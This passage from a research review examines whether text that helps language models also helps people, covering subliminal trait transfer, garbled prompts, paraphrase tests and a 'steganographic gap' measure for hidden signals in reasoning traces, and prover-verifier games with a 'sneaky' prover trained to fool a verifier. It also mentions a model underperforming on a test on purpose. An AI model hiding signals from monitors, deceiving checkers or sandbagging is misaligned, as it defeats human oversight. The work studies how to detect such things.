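Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters and shared its base model. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised this student's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

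Part of the signal can be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at roughly the same frequencies but independently of the surrounding numbers. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% survived in OLMo models, where they tested one preference.

When a trait passes easily to an unrelated model, the text may contain readable clues. In a variant of the experiment, a teacher that favors something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and researchers remove any answer that refers to it. The preference can still pass to other model families, but according to work that Feng and colleagues cite, people and model judges can often find traces of it in the answers.

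In all these experiments the student trains on the text, whereas most models that are given summaries and reasoning traces only read them. Subliminal learning is therefore most relevant when the reader trains together with the writer, or later trains on the writer's output. The experiments don't show that a model would pick up a trait by reading a single summary.

### Prompts that look like nonsense

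Text that people can't read is not always specific to one model. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced ordinary prompts with unintelligible strings that led a model to behave in much the same way, and found that the strings also worked on other models. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-made prompts activate different parts of a network from human-written ones. The paper suggests that machine-made prompts may transfer between models because language models have similar designs and learn from partly the same web text.

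Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, measured transfer directly. They used two models to search for garbled versions of short passages that a model could still turn back into the original. They then asked those two models and five others plain-English questions about the garbled passages. One set of passages contained invented facts, so the models could not answer from memory, and the other contained simple arithmetic problems. For comparison, they tested the original passages and a version with the words shuffled and some special characters added. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

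| Passages | Readers | Original | Shuffled | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two search models | 93 | 48 | 90 |
| Invented facts | Five other models | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Arithmetic | Two search models | 74 | 16 | 31 |
| Arithmetic | Five other models | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The five other models scored about 26 points higher with the garbled text than with the shuffled text, so they were doing more than picking out familiar words. They also beat the search models on the garbled arithmetic, which would be hard to explain if the text were a private code. Skill also seems to matter, since the two smallest of the five scored 63% and 65% on the invented facts, while the other three scored 88% to 93%.

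Other optimised prompts transfer less well. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that readable prompts transferred better between models that match images with text than garbled prompts, which behaved like codes for one particular model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved the new model's puzzle-solving, 16 made it worse and two made no difference. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse.

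Whether people can read a text and whether other models can use it are therefore separate questions, and each needs its own test.

### Rewording the text

If a text works through its ordinary meaning, a faithful paraphrase should work about as well. Suppose a downstream model scores 40% alone, 70% with a text and 64% with a paraphrase of it. The paraphrase has lost a fifth of the 30-point gain. Translation is a stronger test because it changes nearly every word, although it may keep the ideas in the same order. Reordering the ideas removes signals that depend on position, but it can also break an argument in which each step relies on the one before. Anthropic's autoencoder descriptions lost little of their usefulness when they were paraphrased, translated or reordered.

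Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, applied a version of this test to reasoning traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct traces that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for mathematics problems. Roger then trained one copy of the newer model's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did almost equally well on mathematics problems, which suggests that the usefulness of the original traces did not depend much on their exact wording.

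Roger also estimated the most that a hidden code could have contributed. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of the code, its total contribution would be at most five times the small difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50. This limit depends on the one-fifth figure, which is Roger's judgment from looking at the paraphrases.

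Roger also checked whether the traces helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute with. A model trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

Paraphrasing a text can fail to remove a signal carried by its meaning. A writer might favour certain true facts, and a good paraphrase would keep them. Anwar and colleagues tested this by planting signals in summaries of loan applications. They trained models to write the summaries and to decide from a summary whether to approve the loan. In this artificial task, the applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, and the planted signal revealed it. Two of the six signals were in the layout, two in the choice of words and two in the meaning. The researchers then paraphrased the summaries, lightly or heavily, and measured how often the model still made the right decision.

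| Location of the signal | Original (%) | Light paraphrase (%) | Heavy paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100, 100 | 100, 96 | 61, 74 |
| Wording | 100, 100 | 84, 50 | 38, 52 |
| Meaning | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 95, 100 |

Each cell gives the results for the two signals of that type. Most signals still worked after light paraphrasing, and even heavy paraphrasing hardly affected those carried by the meaning. The 38% is worse than guessing, which suggests that heavy paraphrasing partly reversed that signal instead of removing it. Anwar and colleagues planted these signals on purpose, and any that arise by accident may be easier to disrupt. But the results show that when a text stays useful after paraphrasing, it may contain no hidden signal, or the signal may have survived too.

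Paraphrasing can also cause a loss by damaging the facts. A model judge found that the heavy paraphrase had changed or lost content in 16% of the summaries. In one case it relabelled annual expenses as monthly, making them twelve times as large. To measure this damage separately, Anwar and colleagues also paraphrased summaries with no planted signal. A model's accuracy on loans that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, probably because the paraphrases had blurred or dropped unfavourable details. This comparison is useful in any paraphrase test, since only a loss larger than the one on clean text suggests a hidden signal.

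Even an accurate rewording can make a text harder for a model to use. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B on the same kind of planning puzzle with different names for the actions and objects. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, depending on the names. It did worst when the new names were already related in ordinary use, such as "plant" and "harvest", perhaps because the model could not set aside their usual meanings. Roger similarly found in exploratory tests that dividing a trace into chunks lowered performance.

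### Changing the reader

Another test is to give the unchanged text to an unrelated model. If the text helps that model just as much, measured against the model's own baseline, the text probably doesn't depend on a private code or on patterns that only one model family shares.

If a text still helps after the reader model is swapped, that doesn't prove it works through its plain meaning. Duan and colleagues' garbled passages also helped models that played no part in creating them. The new reader may share quirks with the original that people lack, or it may work out a simple code. For the same reasons, a particular text may contain a hidden signal even if the ranking of writers stays the same across readers.

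If the new reader model gains less from the text than the original reader did, it may be weaker, lack background knowledge or handle the format badly. Or the text may rely on something that only the original reader and related models can use.

Testing a text on several new readers helps separate these explanations. If the text helps most models except the weakest, those models probably lack the ability to use it. If it helps only models built from the same base, including the weaker ones, it more likely relies on a pattern those models share. If it helps only a reader that trained with the writer, the two may have developed a code.

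### Removing one claim at a time

Rewording the text and changing the reader both test the text as a whole. To find which parts matter, a researcher can delete one claim at a time and measure how much of the gain disappears. Suppose a summary of a drug trial helps a reader answer whether the drug worked. Deleting the trial's result should lower the reader's accuracy. If deleting a sentence about the hospital's car park lowers it just as much, that sentence may carry a signal beyond its plain meaning.

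This test misses information that the text gives twice. If two sentences both give the trial's result, deleting either one makes no difference, and only deleting both would show that the reader needs it. The test can also miss a signal spread thinly over many sentences. A drop in the reader's performance doesn't always indicate a hidden signal, because a sentence that looks irrelevant may define a term the reader needs later. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length helps rule out an effect of length alone.

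The main difficulty is judging which sentences should affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step in a reasoning trace affected the answer and tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text. This worked reasonably well for traces that led to wrong answers, but hardly at all for traces that led to right answers. A step that affects the answer more than its text suggests is therefore weak evidence of a hidden signal.

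Deleting words at random avoids that judgment. Roger removed words from both the original and the paraphrased traces before training a weaker base model on them. Removing 5% of the words reduced performance slightly, and removing 20% reduced it much more. The two kinds of trace showed no significant difference. If the originals had relied on a fragile code, the deletions should have reduced performance more with them than with the paraphrases. But Roger calls the evidence ambiguous because this model had trouble imitating badly damaged text of any kind.

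### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues combine a change of reader with a baseline for each reader. They compare the intended reader, which may know a code, with a reader of similar ability that doesn't know it. The steganographic gap is

gap = intended reader's gain − comparison reader's gain

Suppose a text raises the intended reader's accuracy from 40% to 70% and the comparison reader's from 40% to 50%. The gap between their gains is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. Dividing this by the intended reader's gain gives a normalised gap of 20 ÷ 30, or two thirds, which means the comparison reader missed two thirds of the benefit the intended reader got from the text. Each gain is an estimate of usable information, based on the performance of particular models.

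The measure requires a task with known answers and a safe way to give the same text to both readers. Nobody has to define what normal text looks like, which helps because ordinary reasoning traces vary so much between models.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure in cases where they controlled what each reader could understand. First, they used the same model for both readers and enciphered a varying share of the words in the comparison reader's copy of a reasoning trace, leaving the intended reader's copy in plain text. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all were.

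They then trained three versions of a small model to track a series of coin flips. One reasoned in ordinary words, one in a small set of code words, and one in a larger set of code words. The table shows the normalised gap when one version read its own traces and another served as the comparison.

| Intended reader | Comparison reader | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger code | Ordinary words | 0.92 |
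| Larger code | Smaller code | 0.29 |
| Smaller code | Ordinary words | 0.70 |
| Any version | The same version | About 0 |

The comparison reader lacked two code words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70, so the number of unknown words did not determine the gap. A reader that already knows part of a code can probably work out more of it from context. When the comparison reader had more time to reason, it recovered the code's meaning more often and the gap shrank.

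The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in some mathematical traces but left the digits unchanged. People would find the result almost unreadable, but the comparison reader could still get the answers from the numbers, so the gap was close to zero. When the task was to say whether a trace mentioned that the model was being tested, the gap was large, because that information was in the words.

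A text can contain an indirect signal without producing a gap. In an earlier version of the loan task, a model learned during training to signal the correct decision through the positive or negative tone of its summaries. An untrained copy could also use this signal, and both models made the right decision about 88% of the time. The normalised gap was −1 because the untrained copy started from a lower baseline and gained about twice as much. By this definition, a signal that any capable reader can pick up is not steganographic.

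The measure also detected all six planted signals in the loan summaries, including the two carried by meaning, which paraphrasing had barely affected. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points.

### Finding a comparable reader

The steganographic gap is easy to interpret only when the two readers are equally good at using ordinary text. In one of the loan results, the comparison reader had learned from short, bulleted summaries and was only 48% accurate on the longer summaries that contained one of the planted signals, which gave a gap of 52 points. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell to about 35 points. About a third of the original gap therefore came from the unfamiliar style.

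A weaker comparison reader can produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is 0 or 1 and the message is that number with random noise added. A reader that answers 1 whenever the message is above one half is right about 69% of the time, while a reader that always answers 1 is right half the time. The gap is about 19 points, even though the message contains no hidden code.

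Different baselines can also make the gap misleading. Suppose the intended reader again goes from 40% to 70%, but a stronger comparison reader goes from 65% to 70%. The gap is 25 points, though both finish with the same score. If a weaker comparison reader goes from 20% to 50%, the gap is zero, though that reader finishes 20 points behind. In Anwar and colleagues' cipher experiment, a smaller comparison model produced negative gaps when most of the trace was in plain text, because it needed the help more. Reporting all four scores alongside the gap makes these cases visible.

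If a suspected code arose during training, a copy of the reader from before that training is a natural comparison. But the training may also have made the reader better at the task, which would widen the gap between the two readers' performance. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several comparison readers of different abilities. If the gap remains even with a very capable comparison reader, a difference in skill is a less likely explanation.

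Factors other than the comparison reader's ability also matter. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Comparison readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the more capable GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 readers may have decoded some of the cipher because they came from the same model family as the writer, or GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have made it less willing to try. Using a closely related comparison reader could therefore hide part of a signal, while using an unrelated one could make ordinary differences between models look like a code.

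A gap of zero doesn't prove that a text is free of hidden content either. A watermark that identifies the company behind a model might be invisible to most readers, but a question-answering task would not reveal it because it would not help anyone answer questions about a document. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there is a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks reduces the number of messages that could go undetected. A model that has information about the test might also do badly on purpose, which would shrink its measured gain.

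Anwar and colleagues also suggest using people as the comparison readers when the purpose is human oversight. The gap would then measure how much more useful information a model gets from a text than a person does, including any difference due to skill or unfamiliar notation.

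## Whether text that helps models also helps people

A person can replace the downstream model in most of these tests, but researchers then have to decide what to measure. They have mainly measured how people rate a text's clarity, how well people do a task using it, and whether people notice its mistakes.

Suppose a model writes a medicine leaflet that tells people to take two tablets a day when the correct dose is one. Readers may rate the leaflet 5 out of 5 for clarity. They may also answer nine out of ten questions about the medicine correctly, because the rest of the leaflet is correct. But hardly anyone will notice the wrong dose without seeing the prescription. A study that reported only the clarity rating would make the leaflet look excellent.

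### Ratings, and the mistakes they miss

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and models can predict them fairly well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares eight traditional readability formulas and five language models with people's judgments of plain-language summaries. The language models matched these judgments more closely than the formulas did. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025), judgments from a panel of models were close to non-experts' preferences, while ROUGE did not capture some of what mattered to them.

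Removing content can also make a text clearer. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific and technical backgrounds preferred a model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But replacing a term such as "NP-hard" with a general phrase made the text less precise.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, collected ratings and tested error detection in the same experiment. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and an explanation of the verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others to omit a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with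 the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Flagged an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people flagged errors even in sound explanations. Above that baseline, a missing step raised the flagging rate by only 24 points, while the other two errors raised it by more than 50. People who missed an error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as for a sound explanation, while people who noticed one gave 1.99. A high trust rating can therefore mean either that the explanation is sound or that the reader missed an error.

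Confident wording also made people less likely to flag an error. They flagged one 40.5% of the time when the explanation used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might". These rates seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. People's trust ratings hardly changed with the wording.

Six models given the same explanations also had the most trouble with missing steps. They caught 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. A model that checks text on people's behalf may therefore miss the same errors they do. Part of the problem was the wording of the question. Describing the types of error in the prompt raised detection of missing steps from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Park and colleagues did not test whether a similar prompt would help people. They acknowledge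 that some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating.

### Using summaries to do something

Pu, Gao and Wan (2024), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, measured how well people do tasks with summaries. They had eight systems summarize 400 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Two systems copied sentences from the article, and the other six were language models of the time, including GPT-3. Twenty university students did the tasks using either an article or one of its summaries, and no student saw two versions of the same article.

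The students answered four questions about an article, chose subject tags for it from a list of 11, or rated how similar two articles were on a scale of 1 to 4. Half of the students got questions written from the human summary, and the other half got questions written from the article. The table shows their scores. Higher is better for questions and tags, but lower is better for similarity, which is scored by average squared error.

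| Task | Full article | Human summary | Average of all nine summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written from the human summary | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Questions written from the article | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Subject tags | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Similarity (error) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.02 |

Summaries saved people about 60% of their time on questions, 59% on tags and 42% on similarity. Accuracy on tags didn't fall, but people's scores on questions written from the article dropped by about half, since a short summary has to leave out most of the details someone might ask about.

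Pu and colleagues conclude that people did better with summaries than with the articles on both tags and similarity, but the averages don't quite support this. On average, the summaries matched the articles on tags and were slightly worse on similarity. The human summaries and those from three of the eight systems did beat the articles on similarity, perhaps because they left out distracting details.

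The human summary also worked better than the full article for answering questions written from that summary, just as the highlights worked better than the articles for the model reader in APES.

Pu and colleagues then checked whether 14 automatic measures could predict which systems' summaries people would find useful. Most compare a summary with the human-written one, but SummaQA has a model answer questions using the summary. The table shows correlations across the eight systems for SummaQA and the word-counting measure ROUGE-1.

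| Human result | SummaQA | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the human summary | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Questions from the article | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Subject tags | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Similarity | 0.43 | 0.48 |

A model's success at answering questions predicted people's success at answering questions, but it was a poor guide to the other two tasks. It was also no better a predictor than word count. The correlation for tags was low partly because the eight systems all scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on that task, which left little difference to predict. All of these correlations are rough because they come from only eight systems, and they don't show whether SummaQA could pick the more useful of two summaries of the same article.

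The ranking of the systems depended on the task. GPT-3's summaries were the best automatic ones for choosing tags and nearly the worst for answering questions. They tended to be more general, with fewer names, places and numbers.

### Rationales that change people's answers

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written justification, or rationale, helps people answer a question they would otherwise get wrong. Five people answered each question before and after reading the rationale, and the researchers took the majority answer each time. They called a rationale useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right, and not useful if it was wrong after people read the rationale. If the majority answer was right both times, the rationale's effect was unclear.

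The table shows the results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The second column gives the writer's own accuracy.

| Writer | Writer's accuracy (%) | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |

Of the models that wrote rationales, the most accurate produced the fewest useful ones and the most that were not useful. Joshi and colleagues also measured, question by question, how well a model's correctness predicted its rationale's usefulness. They used Theil's U, which is 0 when one variable gives no information about another and 1 when it determines the other completely. The value was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on a set of science questions. Similarity to a human-written rationale was hardly more informative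 about usefulness.

Some rationales in the "not useful" column misled people, but others only failed to correct people who were already wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe both kinds as misleading. The "useful" column is also limited, since a rationale can only count as useful if people were wrong without it.

Some useful rationales were false. One question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The rationale dated the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888. It led people to the correct answer, "yes". People can answer correctly with the help of a false text, just as a model can reconstruct an activation from a false description.

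A better predictor was whether the rationale helped with similar questions it had not been written for. Some of these questions rephrased the original, some changed it so that the answer flipped, and others needed the same kind of reasoning. For example, a rationale for "Can vitamin C rich fruits be bad for health?" might also help someone answer "Can oranges be bad for health?" Useful rationales improved people's accuracy on the new questions, while those that were not useful often reduced it.

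Joshi and colleagues turned this into an automatic score, GEN-U, by replacing the people with two small models. One answers the new questions alone, and the other answers them with the original rationale. Each new question then gets one of three scores:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if it is right both times
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale

The rationale's overall score is the most common of these values. If three new questions score 1, 1 and 0, the rationale scores 1.

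The link between GEN-U and usefulness to people, again measured by Theil's U, was 0.227, which is weak but much stronger than the link with the writer's accuracy. New questions probably help because, as in tests of counterfactual simulatability, a text can give away the original answer without revealing the new one.

The researchers also trained T5-Large further, using GEN-U as a reward. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy fell by two points. The benefit of training on a model reader's results carried over to people only slightly, as one might expect from such a weak predictor.

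### Traces that are good for training

The clearest conflict between models and people comes from a study of reasoning traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used questions about events that overlap in time. One gives a list of a man's jobs with dates and asks where else he worked while he was employed at a certain university. The researchers prepared four kinds of trace for such questions:

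- traces written by DeepSeek R1, which tend to be long and wandering
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the R1 trace
- short correct traces produced by a program, which name the type of overlap and quote the relevant fact

Four small models were trained on each kind of trace. In three of the four, training on R1's traces gave the most accurate answers, while training on the program's traces gave some of the least accurate.

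They then showed the traces to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
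| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Across the questions about clarity and faithfulness, R1's traces averaged about 3.4 and the program's about 4.8. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the ranking by usefulness for training.

These ratings are good evidence that people find R1's traces tiring to read, but they don't show much more. Participants already had the answer, so the study did not measure whether a trace would help them find it. The 15 researchers who rated traces for Pal and colleagues didn't have to use them either. People gave the highest rating in the table to the program's traces for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion. But a program wrote those traces by looking up the relevant fact, so they are not a record of any model's reasoning.

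Training on a text also differs from reading it. A model that reads a trace can use the trace's content to solve the problem at hand. A model that trains on thousands of traces adjusts its weights and then answers new questions without seeing any of them, so it may learn habits or a format whether or not the content is right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this by training models on traces that cited the wrong fact but ended with the right answer. On the questions about overlapping events, one small Qwen model scored 63.9% after training on these traces, 52.9% after training on correct traces, and 60.3% after training on answers alone. On questions from a search engine, however, training on correct traces gave 26.3% and training on wrong ones gave 20.3%.

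*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Researchers trained models on traces that had been swapped between unrelated mathematics problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in their training, although they never wrote a valid trace. A reader would be unlikely to get that much help from reasoning about a different problem. In Aggarwal and colleagues' transfer test, a single planted error often misled a reader.

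The results for R1's traces therefore show that the best training material can be unpleasant to read, not that text which helps a model in context is hard for people. Length may explain why the traces are both good for training and unpleasant to read, since a long trace gives a model more practice at solving problems step by step and gives a person more to read.

Other recent work suggests why people struggle with such traces. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in models' reasoning complained that the traces were too long and repetitive. They lost track of which statement supported which when a trace corrected itself or jumped ahead. Some of this difficulty comes from how the reasoning is displayed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked reasoning faster and more accurately with interactive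 displays than with an ordinary block of text.

### Training a model to convince a weak checker

The strongest evidence that a model can substitute for human readers comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school math problems so that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the verifier had taken about a thousandth as much computing power as training the prover.

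The method aims for two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it. Training for soundness requires someone to write deceptive solutions, so the prover plays two roles. Each round has three steps:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds.
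2. A fresh copy of the prover trains by reinforcement learning. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns them for wrong solutions that do.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round, so a trick that worked once is unlikely to work again.

The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch:

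- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or less

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the values of V′ are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the top solution is wrong and the other three are right, the rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1. The convincing wrong solution gets the largest penalty, but the two correct solutions that failed to convince the verifier also lose a point each. A prover trained only for correct answers would earn full reward for all three correct solutions, however confusing they were.

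In early rounds the sneaky prover could fool the verifier with nonsense. One of its solutions discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. By the fourth round its mistakes were much harder to spot. In a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon, it sets up the division correctly but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The sneaky prover also needed more and more training to find errors that fooled the verifier.

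### What time-limited people could check

Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and excluded four people who did no better than guessing.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a comparison prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. People checked them more slowly than the original model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors.

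People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster from round to round. By the end, they could check them as well as they could check the original model's, even though the prover now solved many more problems. However, the prover's accuracy had improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained just for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

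The human result is ambiguous because the researchers seem to have counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right, but they asked people to judge the whole solution. A careful person who rejected bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer would then have been marked wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, where a program could check each step, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning. That paper used small models and artificial problems, but some of the apparent human errors on the almost unreadable solutions may have been reasonable judgments.

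The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds, as expected if deceptions that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated the training with small open models. Their prover solved 22.3% of problems after prover-verifier training and 57.0% after training only for right answers, so the legibility tax was even larger than in the original study. It may have been so large because their prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. Following a suggestion from the original study, they then had one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite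 the solution for the verifier, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not have people check them. Their study therefore confirms that prover-verifier training lowers accuracy, but the evidence that it helps people still comes from the original experiment.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different human measures, which probably explains much of the conflict. In the prover-verifier study, people had to tell right solutions from wrong ones, the task that the training had prepared the solutions for. Pu and colleagues found the best match between models and people when both were answering questions. Bhambri and colleagues compared a model's accuracy after training with people's impressions of a text, and there is little reason to expect those to agree. Someone who rated an R1 trace as exhausting might still find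 the right answer with it.

The verifier's strength also matters. A small verifier can't solve the problem or fill in missing steps, so the prover has to spell those steps out, which also suits a person reading in a hurry. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to follow. A verifier a tenth of the usual size was too weak, and the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. Verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size gave similar training results. These limits are approximate because the researchers did not tune the training separately for each size.

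Training a writer against a frozen reader that only receives honest attempts does not reward it for making errors visible. The sneaky prover changes this, because the verifier has to learn to tell good solutions from convincing imitations. Kirchner and colleagues also tried training without assigned roles, rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, which they still retrained each round. The verifier became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. This comparison came from the same flawed pilot, so it only hints that the adversary was necessary. The summarizers trained to help a downstream agent had no adversary.

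Grade-school mathematics also suits this approach unusually well because everything needed to check a solution is on the page and the training problems have known answers. By contrast, a person checking a rationale about Al Capone needs to know when the Harlem Renaissance took place, and clearer writing won't supply the date. The small models in Roytburg and colleagues' study had the same trouble with graduate-level science. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also points out that a human reviewer may misjudge even a prescribed step, so a proof that an ideal verifier can't be fooled doesn't carry over to a person.

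Finally, the 45-second limit is a reasonable model of someone who has to review many outputs, but it heavily penalises long solutions. With ten minutes and a sheet of paper, people might have checked those solutions much better, and the advantage of the prover-verifier solutions could have been smaller.
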